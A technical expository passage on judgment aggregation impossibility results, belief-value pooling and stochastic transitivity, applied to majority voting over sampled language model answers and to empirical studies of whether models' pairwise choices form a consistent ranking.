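A cleverer rule than majority voting might seem to be the answer. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that a large family of rules must fail in the same way. They consider questions that include two propositions P and Q, the combined proposition "P and Q", and its negation. The pooled judgments should be *complete* (for each proposition, the group accepts it or its negation), *consistent* (never both) and *deductively closed* (the group accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). The theorem says that no rule can guarantee this while also meeting three conditions:

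- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of individual judgments, provided that each individual's own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- *Anonymity*: swapping the judgments of two individuals changes nothing.
- *Systematicity*: the verdict on a proposition depends only on who accepts it, and in the same way for every proposition.

Three samples are enough to see why. The first accepts both P and Q, the second accepts only P, and the third only Q. P, Q, and "not both P and Q" then have two supporters each. Under anonymity and systematicity, the rule can depend only on the number of supporters, so it must accept all three propositions or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", which implies P, a proposition it rejected. For larger odd numbers, we can add samples in pairs,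 one accepting both P and Q and the other neither. Each pair gives all three propositions one more supporter, so the argument still holds. With an even number of samples, "P and Q" and its negation can tie, and the rule must then accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which violates completeness.

The proof doesn't depend on majority voting, so it also rules out two-thirds thresholds and unanimity rules. Systematicity is the most doubtful condition because it forbids treating a premise differently from a conclusion. Dietrich and List prove a similar result without this condition that also covers numerical estimates. They require only that the pooled value for each question depend on the individual values for that question, plus some modest conditions on fairness and stability. The conflict remains whenever three or more quantities are linked, such as when one is the product of two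 others.

### Ways out and their costs

The most common remedy is to vote only on *premises* and derive the rest. In the climate example, a system that votes on p and on "if p then q" must accept q, overruling two of its three samples. With more premises, it can overrule every sample. List and Pettit describe three workers who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each thinks the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss is bearable, and each doubts a different one of these. Every premise passes by two votes to one, so by voting on premises the workers approve a sacrifice that all three reject.

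The result also depends on which questions count as premises. In the climate example, if the group votes on p and q, it accepts p, rejects q and concludes that "if p then q" is false. Output per worker and number of workers are natural premises for GDP, but Dietrich and List warn that a system as interconnected as the climate may have no clear line between premises and conclusions.

Voting on the *conclusion* alone avoids overruling the samples on the question that matters most. But if the winning conclusion conflicts with the majority views on the premises, the system can't give consistent reasons for it without reversing one of those majorities. Self-consistency votes on the conclusion alone, which can also reduce accuracy. Suppose the right answer is yes exactly when two conditions both hold, and each sample judges each condition correctly with probability 0.7, independently. When both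 hold, a sample answers yes only 49% of the time. With 25 samples, a majority vote on the answer is then right about 46% of the time, while voting on each condition and combining the results is right about 97% of the time. When only one condition holds, voting on the answer is slightly more accurate, at nearly 100% compared with 98%. These results favor premise voting, but it requires software that can identify the same steps in differently worded chains of reasoning.

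A third approach picks the consistent set of judgments *nearest* to the samples, meaning the one with the fewest total disagreements. In the climate example, each sample's own set has four disagreements with the other two samples, and the only other consistent set has five, so the three samples' sets tie. If 40 of 100 samples follow the first pattern and 30 follow each of the others, the first pattern wins with 120 disagreements against 140. This overturns the 60 to 40 vote against q, the closest of the three votes. The result is always consistent, but the verdict on one question can change because the samples' answers to another change. The verdict also depends on how the questions are divided up, since a claim that appears twice in slightly different words counts twice.

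Some systems could instead return no verdict when support is weak. With k linked questions, the accepted propositions cannot contradict one another as long as each needs the support of more than (k−1)/k of the samples. Fewer than 1/k of the samples then reject each accepted proposition, so at least one sample accepts them all, and its judgments are consistent. With three questions, each proposition needs more than two thirds support, so the climate example, where every vote splits exactly two to one, produces no verdict. With ten questions, each needs more than 90%. List and Pettit think that a group bound by such a rule could rarely act.

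Returning the most common complete set of answers is also safe, because some sample gave it. But if each sample answers twenty linked questions, few sets are likely to appear twice.

### When samples differ in both beliefs and values

A recommendation usually rests on a belief about what will happen and a view of how good it would be. Suppose a system advises a town on whether to redesign its market square, at a cost of 0.1 on some scale of value. Sample 1 gives a probability of 0.9 that tourist numbers will rise and 0.1 that they will fall. It values the redesign at +1 if they rise and −1 if they fall. Sample 2 has the opposite probabilities and values. Each sample's expected value for the redesign is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = +0.7, so both recommend it. If the system averages the probabilities and values separately, it gets a probability of 0.5 and a value of 0 for each outcome. The pooled expected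 value is −0.1, so the system rejects the redesign that both samples recommend.

The samples agree only because two disagreements cancel out. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) illustrates such "spurious unanimity" with a duel. Each man values winning at 1, calling the duel off at 0 and dying at −5. Both want to fight because each believes he has at least an 85% chance of winning. At least one of them must be badly mistaken. In the market square case, the two samples' values average −0.1 whichever sample is right about the tourists.

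Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, studied groups whose beliefs depend only on their members' beliefs and whose values depend only on their members' values. They required a group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose an act when every member would prefer another (the *Pareto* condition). They proved that only dictatorial rules for pooling beliefs, which copy one fixed member, meet all these conditions. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) cites a related 1995 theorem by Philippe Mongin, that when people disagree about both beliefs and tastes, only a dictatorship can respect their unanimous preferences and also maximise expected value. For a system built on samples, a dictatorship means using one sample and ignoring the others.

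A system could keep the Pareto condition and give up pooling beliefs and preferences separately, for example by averaging the samples' expected values. It then approves the redesign at +0.7. But suppose it first learns whether tourist numbers will rise. If they will, sample 1 values the redesign at +0.9 and sample 2 at −1.1, which averages −0.1. If they will not, the two values swap and the average is the same. The system would therefore approve the redesign before learning whether tourist numbers will rise, but reject it after learning either answer.

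Gilboa and colleagues prefer to weaken the Pareto condition, so that the group must follow a unanimous preference only when its members agree on the probabilities involved. They prove that this weaker condition holds exactly when the group's probabilities are a weighted sum of its members' probabilities and its values are a weighted sum of their values. The group then need not approve the redesign, since the samples disagree about the tourists. The drawback is that such a system will sometimes act against the recommendation of every sample.

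A weighted sum of beliefs can also depend on whether the system pools before or after it updates on new evidence. Suppose both samples consider a new report nine times as likely if tourist numbers will rise as if they won't. Sample 1 moves from 0.9 to about 0.99 and sample 2 from 0.1 to 0.5, for an average of 0.74. Averaging first gives 0.5, which the report raises to 0.9. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows that a group can both maximise expected value and update correctly if it combines values linearly and beliefs geometrically, and that under mild conditions no other way of pooling achieves this. For a yes-or-no event, equal-weight geometric pooling takes the geometric mean of the odds. The two samples' initial odds of 9 and 1/9 pool to 1, and the report raises the pooled odds to 9, or a probability of 0.9. Updating before pooling gives the same result. A weakness of geometric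 pooling is that a single sample that gives an event zero probability forces the pooled probability to zero.

Unanimity still has some value. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) argues that it is more plausible to follow a unanimous panel when its members know the subject well, even if their beliefs differ. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) examines conditions that respect unanimity when members share the same tastes. A system can apply either idea only if it knows why its samples agree. In the market square case, the samples all make the same recommendation, so a tally would not reveal the conflict. To find it, the system would have to ask each sample separately how likely the outcomes are and how good each would be, then check that these answers explain the recommendation.

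## When does voting on repeated comparisons recover a consistent ranking?

A system that has to rank several options often compares them in pairs. It draws many samples of "A or B?", many of "B or C?" and so on, and takes a majority vote on each pair. Sometimes this removes scattered mistakes and leaves a ranking, but in Condorcet's example it produces a cycle. Given enough samples, the outcome depends only on the choice probabilities. The votes form a ranking if those probabilities satisfy what psychologists who study repeated human choices call weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A is chosen over B more than half the time, and B over C more than half the time, then A is chosen over C more than half the time.

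### Three conditions on choice probabilities

Take three options and label them so that p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least 1/2. *Stochastic transitivity* limits how low p(A,C) can then be, and it comes in three strengths:

- *weak*: p(A,C) ≥ 1/2
- *moderate*: p(A,C) ≥ min[p(A,B), p(B,C)]
- *strong*: p(A,C) ≥ max[p(A,B), p(B,C)]

The condition must hold for every three options and every labelling that fits the description. Strong implies moderate, and moderate implies weak.

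| p(A,B) | p(B,C) | p(A,C) | Strongest condition met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.78 | Strong |
| 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.61 | Moderate |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Weak |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | None |

The second row comes from a snack experiment that Si (2026) uses as an example in *Is Complexity the Problem?*. People picked KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. The majority choices still give one ranking, but people split more evenly between the first and last snacks than between the first two. One possible reason is that some pairs are harder to compare. Choosing between two laptops is easy if they differ only in colour, but harder if they have different operating systems and storage, even when one is clearly worth more to the buyer.

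### The recovery theorem

Suppose that no choice probability is exactly 1/2. As the number of samples per pair grows, the chance that the majority votes form a ranking approaches 100% if weak stochastic transitivity holds and 0% if it fails.

The first step of the proof uses the jury theorem, which implies that the chance of a majority choosing the less likely option of a pair shrinks to zero as the number of samples grows. The number of pairs is fixed, so the chance of this happening in at least one pair also shrinks to zero. With enough samples, the majority relation therefore almost certainly depends only on whether each choice probability is above or below one half.

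If the weak condition holds and A beats B, then A also beats everything that B beats. A therefore has at least one more win than B, because it beats B itself. So no two options have the same number of wins, and sorting them by wins gives the consistent ranking, with the winner of every pair above the loser.

If the weak condition fails, there are three options A, B and C with p(A,B) ≥ 1/2 and p(B,C) ≥ 1/2 but p(A,C) < 1/2. Since there are no ties, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so no ranking agrees with all three results.

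Voting removes noise around a ranking but cannot remove a cycle in the choice probabilities. The majority shows which option is preferred but not how strongly, so with enough votes a 51% preference looks as definite as a 99% one.

The weak condition is harder to meet with more options. With n options there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, and each choice probability can be on either side of one half. Si points out that only n! of these patterns are rankings. That is 6 of 8 patterns for three options, 120 of 1,024 for five, and about one in ten million for ten. If ten options do form a ranking, something in how the samples choose must be producing it.

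Exact ties need separate treatment because the vote on a tied pair can go either way, however many samples the system draws. If A and B tie and both beat C, the vote still gives a consistent ranking, either A B C or B A C. But if all three pairs are tied, the weak condition holds and the votes still form a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles. Choice probabilities of exactly 1/2 are probably rare, but a probability of 0.501 has much the same effect in any vote of practical size.

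### One score per option

The best-known models of paired comparison guarantee a ranking. In the models of Thurstone (1927) and of Bradley and Terry (1952), every option has a fixed score s. Each comparison adds a fresh random error to both scores and picks the option with the higher total. Thurstone's errors follow the normal distribution. The Bradley-Terry model's errors follow the Gumbel distribution, which leads to a simple formula:

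$$p(A,B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Choices are transitive if the errors are independent and all come from the same distribution. A beats B when B's error minus A's error is less than s_A − s_B, the gap between their scores. Because the errors come from one distribution, their difference is symmetric around zero and has the same distribution for every pair. So p(A,B) = F(s_A − s_B), where F is a single increasing function with F(0) = 1/2. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then s_A > s_B > s_C. The gap between A and C is at least as large as either of the other two gaps, so p(A,C) is at least as large as both p(A,B) and p(B,C), which is the strong condition. Makhijani and Ugander (2018) use the same fact about the errors to prove the weak condition in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*.

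The assumed distribution of the errors makes little difference. If p(A,B) is 0.7 and p(B,C) is 0.6, the Bradley-Terry model predicts 0.778 for p(A,C) and Thurstone's model predicts 0.782.

When a language model answers with a single token, the softmax formula has the Bradley-Terry form, with each option's logit divided by the temperature as its score. The samples would follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly if each option's logit stayed the same across pairings. But the model computes its logits from the whole prompt, including the rival option, so an option's logit may change from one pairing to another. Chawla and colleagues found that the repeated choices of seven open-weight models violate the strong condition by more than sampling noise would explain. This rules out a single score with identical errors, but not a ranking, which needs only the weak condition.

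The softmax formula also implies that temperature can neither create nor remove a cycle when the answer is one token. Temperature moves p(A,B) toward or away from one half, but never across it. A vote over many samples therefore returns the answer that was already more likely, and software that can read the token probabilities can find that answer without sampling. This no longer holds if the model reasons before it answers, because temperature can change which line of reasoning is most common.

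### When the noise differs between options

In practice, the errors are unlikely to have the same distribution for every option. Suppose a system compares three suppliers, A, B and C, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for A and B, which have thorough records, and 3 for C, which has patchy ones. Then p(A,B) is 0.92, p(B,C) is 0.63 and p(A,C) is 0.74. The strong condition fails because C is hard to compare with either of the others, but the moderate condition holds and voting still recovers the ranking A, B, C.

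This is an instance of a more general result. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) studies models in which the probability of choosing one option over another depends on their difference in value divided by a measure of how different the options are. That measure must behave like a distance, so the figure for A and C cannot exceed the sum of the figures for A and B and for B and C. The family includes models with normal errors that are correlated or vary in size. He and Natenzon prove that a model of this kind fits a set of choice probabilities if and only if the probabilities are moderately transitive (in a version of the condition slightly stricter about ties than the one above).

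The weak condition holds whenever the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, however large they are. The difference between two such errors is also symmetric around zero, so the option with the higher score wins more than half the time.

Three dice show how. Each number appears on two faces:

- die A: 2, 4, 9
- die B: 1, 6, 8
- die C: 3, 5, 7

A beats B in 5 of the 9 equally likely combinations, because A's 9 beats every face of B, and its 2 and 4 each beat only the 1. B beats C in 5 of 9, because B's 8 beats every face of C, and its 6 beats the 3 and the 5. C beats A in 5 of 9, because C's 3 beats the 2, and its 5 and 7 each beat the 2 and the 4. All three dice average 5, so they represent options with the same score but differently distributed errors. A's errors, for example, are −3, −1 and +4.

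If each pair of dice is rolled once, the results form a cycle about 26% of the time. If a majority of 101 rolls decides each pair, they form a cycle about 66% of the time, and with 1,001 rolls, over 99.9% of the time. A system would behave like this if each sample's reasoning simulated one possible outcome for each supplier and picked the better one. The vote would then measure which supplier is more likely to have the better outcome, and that relation can be cyclic.

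Cycles of this kind can be fairly strong. Makhijani and Ugander describe a set of four dice in which each beats the next two times in three. With three independent dice, at least one of the three winning probabilities must be 0.618 or lower, a limit that Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, credit to earlier work. Condorcet's three rankings give 2/3 on every pair, which exceeds this limit, so they cannot come from independent errors, whatever their distribution.

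### Cycles among single answers

Rubinstein and Segal study a chooser who compares two options by drawing a fresh random value for each and picking the higher one. If the chooser compares each pair of three options only once, the choices form a cycle with probability at most 8/27, or about 30%, whatever distributions the values come from.

Their proof first shows that the worst case has a simple form. One option, A, always has the same middle value. B is above everything with probability b and otherwise falls below A, while C is above A but below B's high value with probability c, and otherwise falls below everything. Then A beats B with probability 1−b, C beats A with probability c, and B beats C with probability 1−c+bc. Adding the chances of the two possible cycles gives

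$$c\,(1-b)\,(1-c+b)$$

The three factors always add up to 2, so their product is largest when each is 2/3, which gives 8/27. This happens when b is 1/3 and c is 2/3.

The limit on how often a cycle occurs is slightly higher, at 1/3, if the chooser instead draws a complete ranking at random for each comparison. The chooser reaches this limit by drawing Condorcet's three rankings with equal probability. A chooser who flips a fair coin for every pair gets a cycle 25% of the time.

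These limits apply to single draws, not to votes, which can be certain to form a cycle, as the dice show. The rate of cycles among single answers also poorly predicts whether a vote will form one. If p(A,B) and p(B,C) are 0.55 and p(A,C) is 0.6, single answers form a cycle 24% of the time, almost as often as with the dice. But a large vote on these probabilities gives the ranking A, B, C, whereas one on the dice gives a cycle.

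Rubinstein and Segal note that if options have identical distributions, the chance that single comparisons produce a cycle through all of them approaches 100% as the number of options grows. A sample that draws one value per option and uses it in every comparison cannot form a cycle, because the values have a consistent order. Asking for all the comparisons at once may therefore make each sample more consistent, but the vote can still form a cycle. If each sample rolled the three dice once and reported their order, A would still beat B in 5 of 9 samples.

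### How many samples a ranking needs

Suppose p(A,B) is 0.55 and the system should make the wrong call on this pair no more than 5% of the time. By the normal approximation, the number of samples is

$$N \approx \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{(p-\tfrac12)^2}$$

where z is 1.645, the point that a normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. This comes to about 270 samples. A full ranking needs every pair to come out right, so the permitted error must be divided among the pairs. The table gives the samples per pair that keep the total chance of any mistake below about 5%, if the favoured option has the same probability p in every pair.

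| p | 2 options (1 pair) | 3 options (3 pairs) | 10 options (45 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 6,800 | 11,300 | 23,400 |
| 0.55 | 270 | 450 | 930 |
| 0.60 | 65 | 110 | 225 |
| 0.70 | 15 | 25 | 50 |

Comparing every pair of ten options at p = 0.55 takes about 42,000 samples. Standard sorting methods need at most 25 of the 45 pairs to rank the options, which cuts the total to about 20,500.

Sorting assumes that a ranking exists, which is a serious drawback. Suppose a system keeps a ranked list and adds each new option by comparing it first with the option at the bottom. Given Condorcet's cycle, it starts with A, places B below A, places C below B and returns A B C, without ever comparing A with C. If the options arrive in the order B, C, A, the same system returns B C A. The user sees a clean ranking each time, but it depends on the order in which the options arrived.

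When a ranking does exist, theory gives the cost fairly precisely. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, cite a 1994 result for the case where every choice probability is at least Δ away from one half and the system knows Δ. Finding the ranking of n options with a chance of error of at most δ then takes a number of comparisons proportional to

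$$\frac{n}{\Delta^2}\,\ln\frac{n}{\delta}$$

in the worst case. A real system rarely knows Δ, so it cannot tell in advance whether 270 samples are enough. Ren and colleagues give a method that doesn't need to know it, and that spends more comparisons on the options that are hardest to separate. Under the strong condition, these are always neighbours in the ranking.

If only the weak condition holds, the model can choose almost evenly between two options that are far apart in the ranking, and this can produce false cycles. If p(A,B) and p(B,C) are 0.9 but p(A,C) is 0.51, a vote of 25 samples per pair almost always gets the first two pairs right but gets the third wrong about 46% of the time, creating a cycle that isn't in the choice probabilities. By the table's first row, reducing that error rate to 5% would take about 6,800 samples of the third pair.

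The strong condition also helps when a system can take only a few samples per pair and the goal is to estimate the probabilities themselves. According to *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), this condition lets a system pool comparisons across pairs, and the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. The moderate and weak conditions do not allow meaningful estimates in that setting.

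### Testing for the weak condition

Sampling error can produce a cycle among the votes, and it can also produce a consistent ranking. Psychologists have argued about how to tell whether such patterns are due to chance since 1969, when Amos Tversky had eight people choose between pairs of gambles, 20 times per pair. He took majority cycles in some people's choices as evidence of intransitive preferences. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed his data with a test designed for this problem and found only one statistically significant violation of transitivity.

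*Transitivity of preferences* explains why ordinary tests of transitivity are unreliable. Testing each pair separately produces too many false alarms, while the usual correction makes the test too weak to detect much when there are many options. The transitivity conditions are also inequalities, so the data can sit on the boundary of what they allow, where the standard chi-square distribution gives wrong answers. The right distribution is a weighted mixture of several chi-squares. False cycles are especially likely in small samples when choice probabilities are near one half.

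Most of these tests assume that the weak condition holds and look for evidence against it. Passing therefore shows only that there was too little evidence of a violation, and with five samples per pair almost any system would pass. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead assumes that the condition fails and concludes that it holds only if the data rule out that assumption.

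The test measures how far the votes are from the nearest possible cycle. For one pair with N samples, if a share r of them favour an option, the evidence that the true probability is on the same side of one half as r is

$$D(r) = 2N\left[r\ln(2r) + (1-r)\ln(2(1-r))\right]$$

For each triple, Toyoda's test adds up D over the pairs whose results would have to be reversed to create a cycle. A cycle can run in either direction, so the test keeps the smaller of the two sums. It then takes the smallest of these sums over all triples and concludes that the weak condition holds if this exceeds 4.23, which gives a false-positive rate of about 5%. The threshold is the same for any number of options.

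Suppose that out of 100 samples per pair, 58 pick A over B, 58 pick B over C and 60 pick A over C. The majority votes match the ranking A, B, C. Reversing only the A–C result would produce a cycle, and the likelihood-ratio statistic against that cycle is 4.03. Reversing the other two results would produce the opposite cycle, for which the statistic is 5.14. The smaller statistic is below the threshold of 4.23, so the test does not confirm a ranking. With 300 samples per pair and the same shares, the smaller statistic rises to 12.1 and the test confirms a ranking.

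In Toyoda's simulations, with 3 to 15 options and 100 to 900 comparisons per pair, the false-positive rate stayed close to 5% even in the worst case, where two pairs are exactly tied. The test assumes that all comparisons are independent. Independence is hard to arrange with people, who may remember their earlier answers, but a system can achieve it by drawing each sample in a separate conversation.

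*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) addresses the narrower question of whether the data fit a model with one score per option. Its tests look for cyclical patterns that such a model cannot produce. When the number of options is fixed, they detect these patterns substantially more often than the classical Kendall–Smith test does.

### What a failed test means

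*Transitivity of preferences* argues that a chooser can fail the weak condition without having cyclic preferences. In its example, a dissertation adviser's student proposes two meeting places each time, and the adviser chooses between them. The adviser picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each in 20 of 30 cases. But she always chooses the place closer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days. The three days give the three rankings of Condorcet's example, so every choice is consistent with that day's ranking.

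A different condition tests for such mixtures. In any single ranking, if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. Averaging over any mixture of rankings gives the *triangle inequality*:

$$p(A,B) + p(B,C) - p(A,C) \le 1$$

The adviser's choices satisfy it, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Another adviser's probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, which violate it because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. No mixture of rankings can produce this second adviser's choices, although they meet the weak condition and a majority vote would still rank the places.

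Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Commentary: "Neural signatures of intransitive preferences"*, therefore treat the weak condition and the mixture of rankings as two separate criteria for transitive preferences. Most evidence suggests that people's preferences are consistent by one criterion or the other. In *Transitivity of preferences*, 18 students chose repeatedly between gambles within each of three sets. Only two of the 54 resulting datasets differed significantly from a mixture of rankings, and both came from the same student. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, all 28 people tested made moral choices that fit a single transitive preference with noise. However, *Identifying nontransitive preferences* finds that 19% and 14% of the cycles in two datasets reflect preferences that no random variation in consistent preferences can explain.

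The source of a cycle does not affect whether voting can produce a ranking. The first adviser's choices would give a majority cycle even though she is never inconsistent, and the second adviser's would not. But the source does affect what a developer can do about the cycle. The first adviser's cycle disappears once the student asks where she is teaching that day, because a vote among her choices on any one day gives a single ranking.

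## Do language models' sampled choices follow one ranking?

Researchers can check whether a model's choice probabilities fit a ranking by giving it the same pairs of options many times. Several groups have done this since 2025. One reports that large models almost never choose in cycles, while another rejects a single ordering for nearly every model and task it tried. These conclusions can both be right because the groups tested different transitivity conditions.

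### Fewer cycles in larger models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gave 23 language models pairs of short statements about the world and asked which one they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. The newest models were from late 2024. The 500 statements ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. They make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some, giving priority to pairs where the preference looked close and to statements that had come up least.

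In most experiments, each choice probability combines 20 answers sampled at temperature 1, ten with the options in one order and ten with them swapped. All the tests use these combined probabilities, so the results describe a system that already pools over samples and option order.

Pooling the two orders matters most for close pairs. On five such pairs, GPT-4o often answered "A" whichever statement came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that models do this to express indifference when they have to pick. They show that a single set of scores predicts held-out choices better when they merge the two orders, which turns "always A" into an even split. A system that asks in only one order can't correct for this. If it lists the kayak before the horse, the horse before the parrot, and the parrot before the kayak, a model that always picks the first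 option will produce a cycle, even though all its samples agree on each pair.

On the merged data, the probability that three randomly chosen statements form a cycle fell sharply as models scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For the largest models it was below 1%, compared with 25% if choices were made by coin flips. The rate is low partly because most random triples contain at least one easy comparison. A rate of 0.5% would still mean about 100,000 cycles among the 20.7 million triples. At that rate, one ranking could summarise the choices very well, but voting on each pair separately would not produce a ranking because of the cycles.

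They also fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each statement has its own average score μ and its own variance σ²:

$$p(A,B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fitted model predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger language models. The accuracy measure reduced each probability to the option it favoured, so a 51% preference counted the same as a 99% one. It therefore shows how well one ranking predicts majority choices, but gives little evidence about the strong condition. As with the supplier whose records were patchy, unequal noise can make the fitted model violate the strong condition, but never the weak one.

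When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted score more than 60% of the time. The ranking therefore also predicts choices in another question format, though far from perfectly.

### Testing the weak condition on gambles

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested the weak condition on ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. Half were base models and half were tuned for chat or instruction following. The models chose between pairs of gambles from five sets of five, and three of the sets came from Tversky's 1969 work. In one set, the gambles ranged from a 7/24 chance of winning 5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning 4.00. Each pair appeared in six formats, which differed in how the chances and the money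 were written. For each format, the researchers drew ten single-token answers with the gambles in each order.

For every combination of language model, gamble set and format, they tested the weak condition and a mixture of rankings separately against a statistical model that allows any choice probabilities. Each test used a *Bayes factor*, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses, and they counted a value below 0.316 as substantial evidence against the condition. The weak condition failed in one of 300 tests and the mixture in ten. All 11 failures came from tuned models, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 occurred in the one format that combined percentages with dollar signs.

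The mixture usually had the highest Bayes factor, but this does not by itself show that the models hold several rankings, because this kind of Bayes factor is higher for a hypothesis that rules out more possibilities, as long as the data fit it. Song and colleagues note that, with five options, about 12% of all possible sets of choice probabilities meet the weak condition and 5% fit a mixture. The Bayes factor is therefore at most about 8 for the weak condition and 20 for the mixture.

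If a model picks at random or always picks the first gamble, its 20 merged answers split about evenly on every pair. Such splits fall well inside the mixture's 5%, so its Bayes factor comes close to 20. The weak condition gets a factor of about 1, because small deviations from even splits rarely form a ranking. Results from a model with firm preferences would tend to favour the weak condition, but only those from Llama 3 70B Instruct, the larger of the two tuned Llama 3 models, generally did. The mixture's success elsewhere may therefore reflect indecision rather than several rankings.

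### Judging answers and ranking people

Cycles are more of a practical problem when a language model acts as a judge. The AlpacaEval benchmark, for instance, has a judge model compare each system's answers with those of a baseline system. Chawla and colleagues cite work by Yi Xu and colleagues, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, which found that judges' preferences are non-transitive and that the resulting ranking of systems depends on the choice of baseline. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, add that Xu and colleagues found this more often when the items were close in quality. Noise around a single ranking would produce the same pattern, because single answers about near-equal options often form cycles. (A later section covers the transitivity of verifiers.)

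Pokharel and colleagues tested models on deciding who should get help first. They used records of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people experiencing homelessness in St. Louis, and of 500 emergency patients. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters compared people in pairs, at a temperature of 0.1 and in a random order. The models compared all 435 pairs within groups of 30 people, and 40% of the pairs in the full lists.

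They counted cycles with a formula that needs only the number of wins. In a set of three with no cycle, exactly one option beats both of the others. If option i wins $s_i$ of its comparisons, it is that option in $\binom{s_i}{2}$ sets of three, so the number of cycles among n options is

$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{s_i}{2}$$

If five options have 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 wins, there is T = 10 − 9 = 1 cycle. Kendall and Smith's *coefficient of consistency* is 1 − T/M, where M is the largest possible number of cycles. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and close to 0 when coin flips decide every comparison in a long list.

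As Pokharel and colleagues sampled more people from each list, the share of triples that formed cycles stayed roughly constant. In a Bradley-Terry model with equally spaced scores, that share would shrink in proportion to 1/n², where n is the number of people sampled. They conclude that the models' noise does not fit the Bradley-Terry assumption that options far apart in the ranking are easier to tell apart.

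The conclusion doesn't follow from this comparison. In the equally spaced model, each new option extends the range of scores, so most triples become easy to order. In the experiment, the shorter lists were random subsets of the longer ones. A random triple from a random subset is a random triple from the whole list, so on average it is equally likely to be a cycle at every length. The share of cyclic triples would therefore have stayed constant even if the models had followed one noisy ranking.

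Llama 3 8B had the highest coefficient of consistency on all four lists. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the most similar rankings from one run to the next, but it was the least consistent of the three models on three of the lists. A system that reruns Qwen and gets much the same ranking each time could treat this as a sign of coherence, although the comparisons behind that ranking are often more contradictory than the other models'.

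### Improving one option at a time

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that fitting scores to a fixed set of statements is too easy a test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took statements from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a seven-step "value ladder" with the original in the middle. To pass, a ladder had to have GPT-5.5 prefer the higher step in at least 95% of comparisons within it and put all seven steps in the intended order. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed these checks and a further one.

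They compared every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder. Each comparison had 20 trials at temperature zero, ten with the options in each order. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose each of a ladder's seven steps over one fixed statement. A curve passes if the win rate never falls from one step to the next.

| Model | Curves passed without reasoning | Curves passed with reasoning |
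|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering helped models of every size, and the middle-sized model did best in both columns. Ajayi and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that coherence emerges with scale.

However, their test is much stricter than the one in *Utility Engineering*. If a model usually picks the improved A over A, the strong condition requires it to choose the improved A over B at least as often as it chooses A over B, so the curve must not fall. A fall from 95% to 90% violates the condition, although a majority vote would choose the ladder statement at both steps. A fall creates a cycle only if it crosses 50%. A model can also pass without any real preference. If it always answers "A" in both orders, merging them gives 50% at every step, and a flat curve passes. The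 failures therefore show that these models often violate the strong condition, but the pass rates do not measure how often voting would produce a cycle.

### Seven models and four tasks

Chawla and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether one ranking is enough to describe a model's choices. They had seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, compare 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks asked for judgments about which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. The other two had right answers and asked which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in a task, with the same number of samples, which the paper does not report, for each of the eight combinations of wording and order.

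To measure violations, they sorted the items by average win rate and took every triple i, j, k in that order. The *deficit* is the average amount by which p(i,k) falls short of the strong condition:

$$D = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(i,j,k)\in T}\max\left(\max[p(i,j),\,p(j,k)]-p(i,k),\ 0\right)$$

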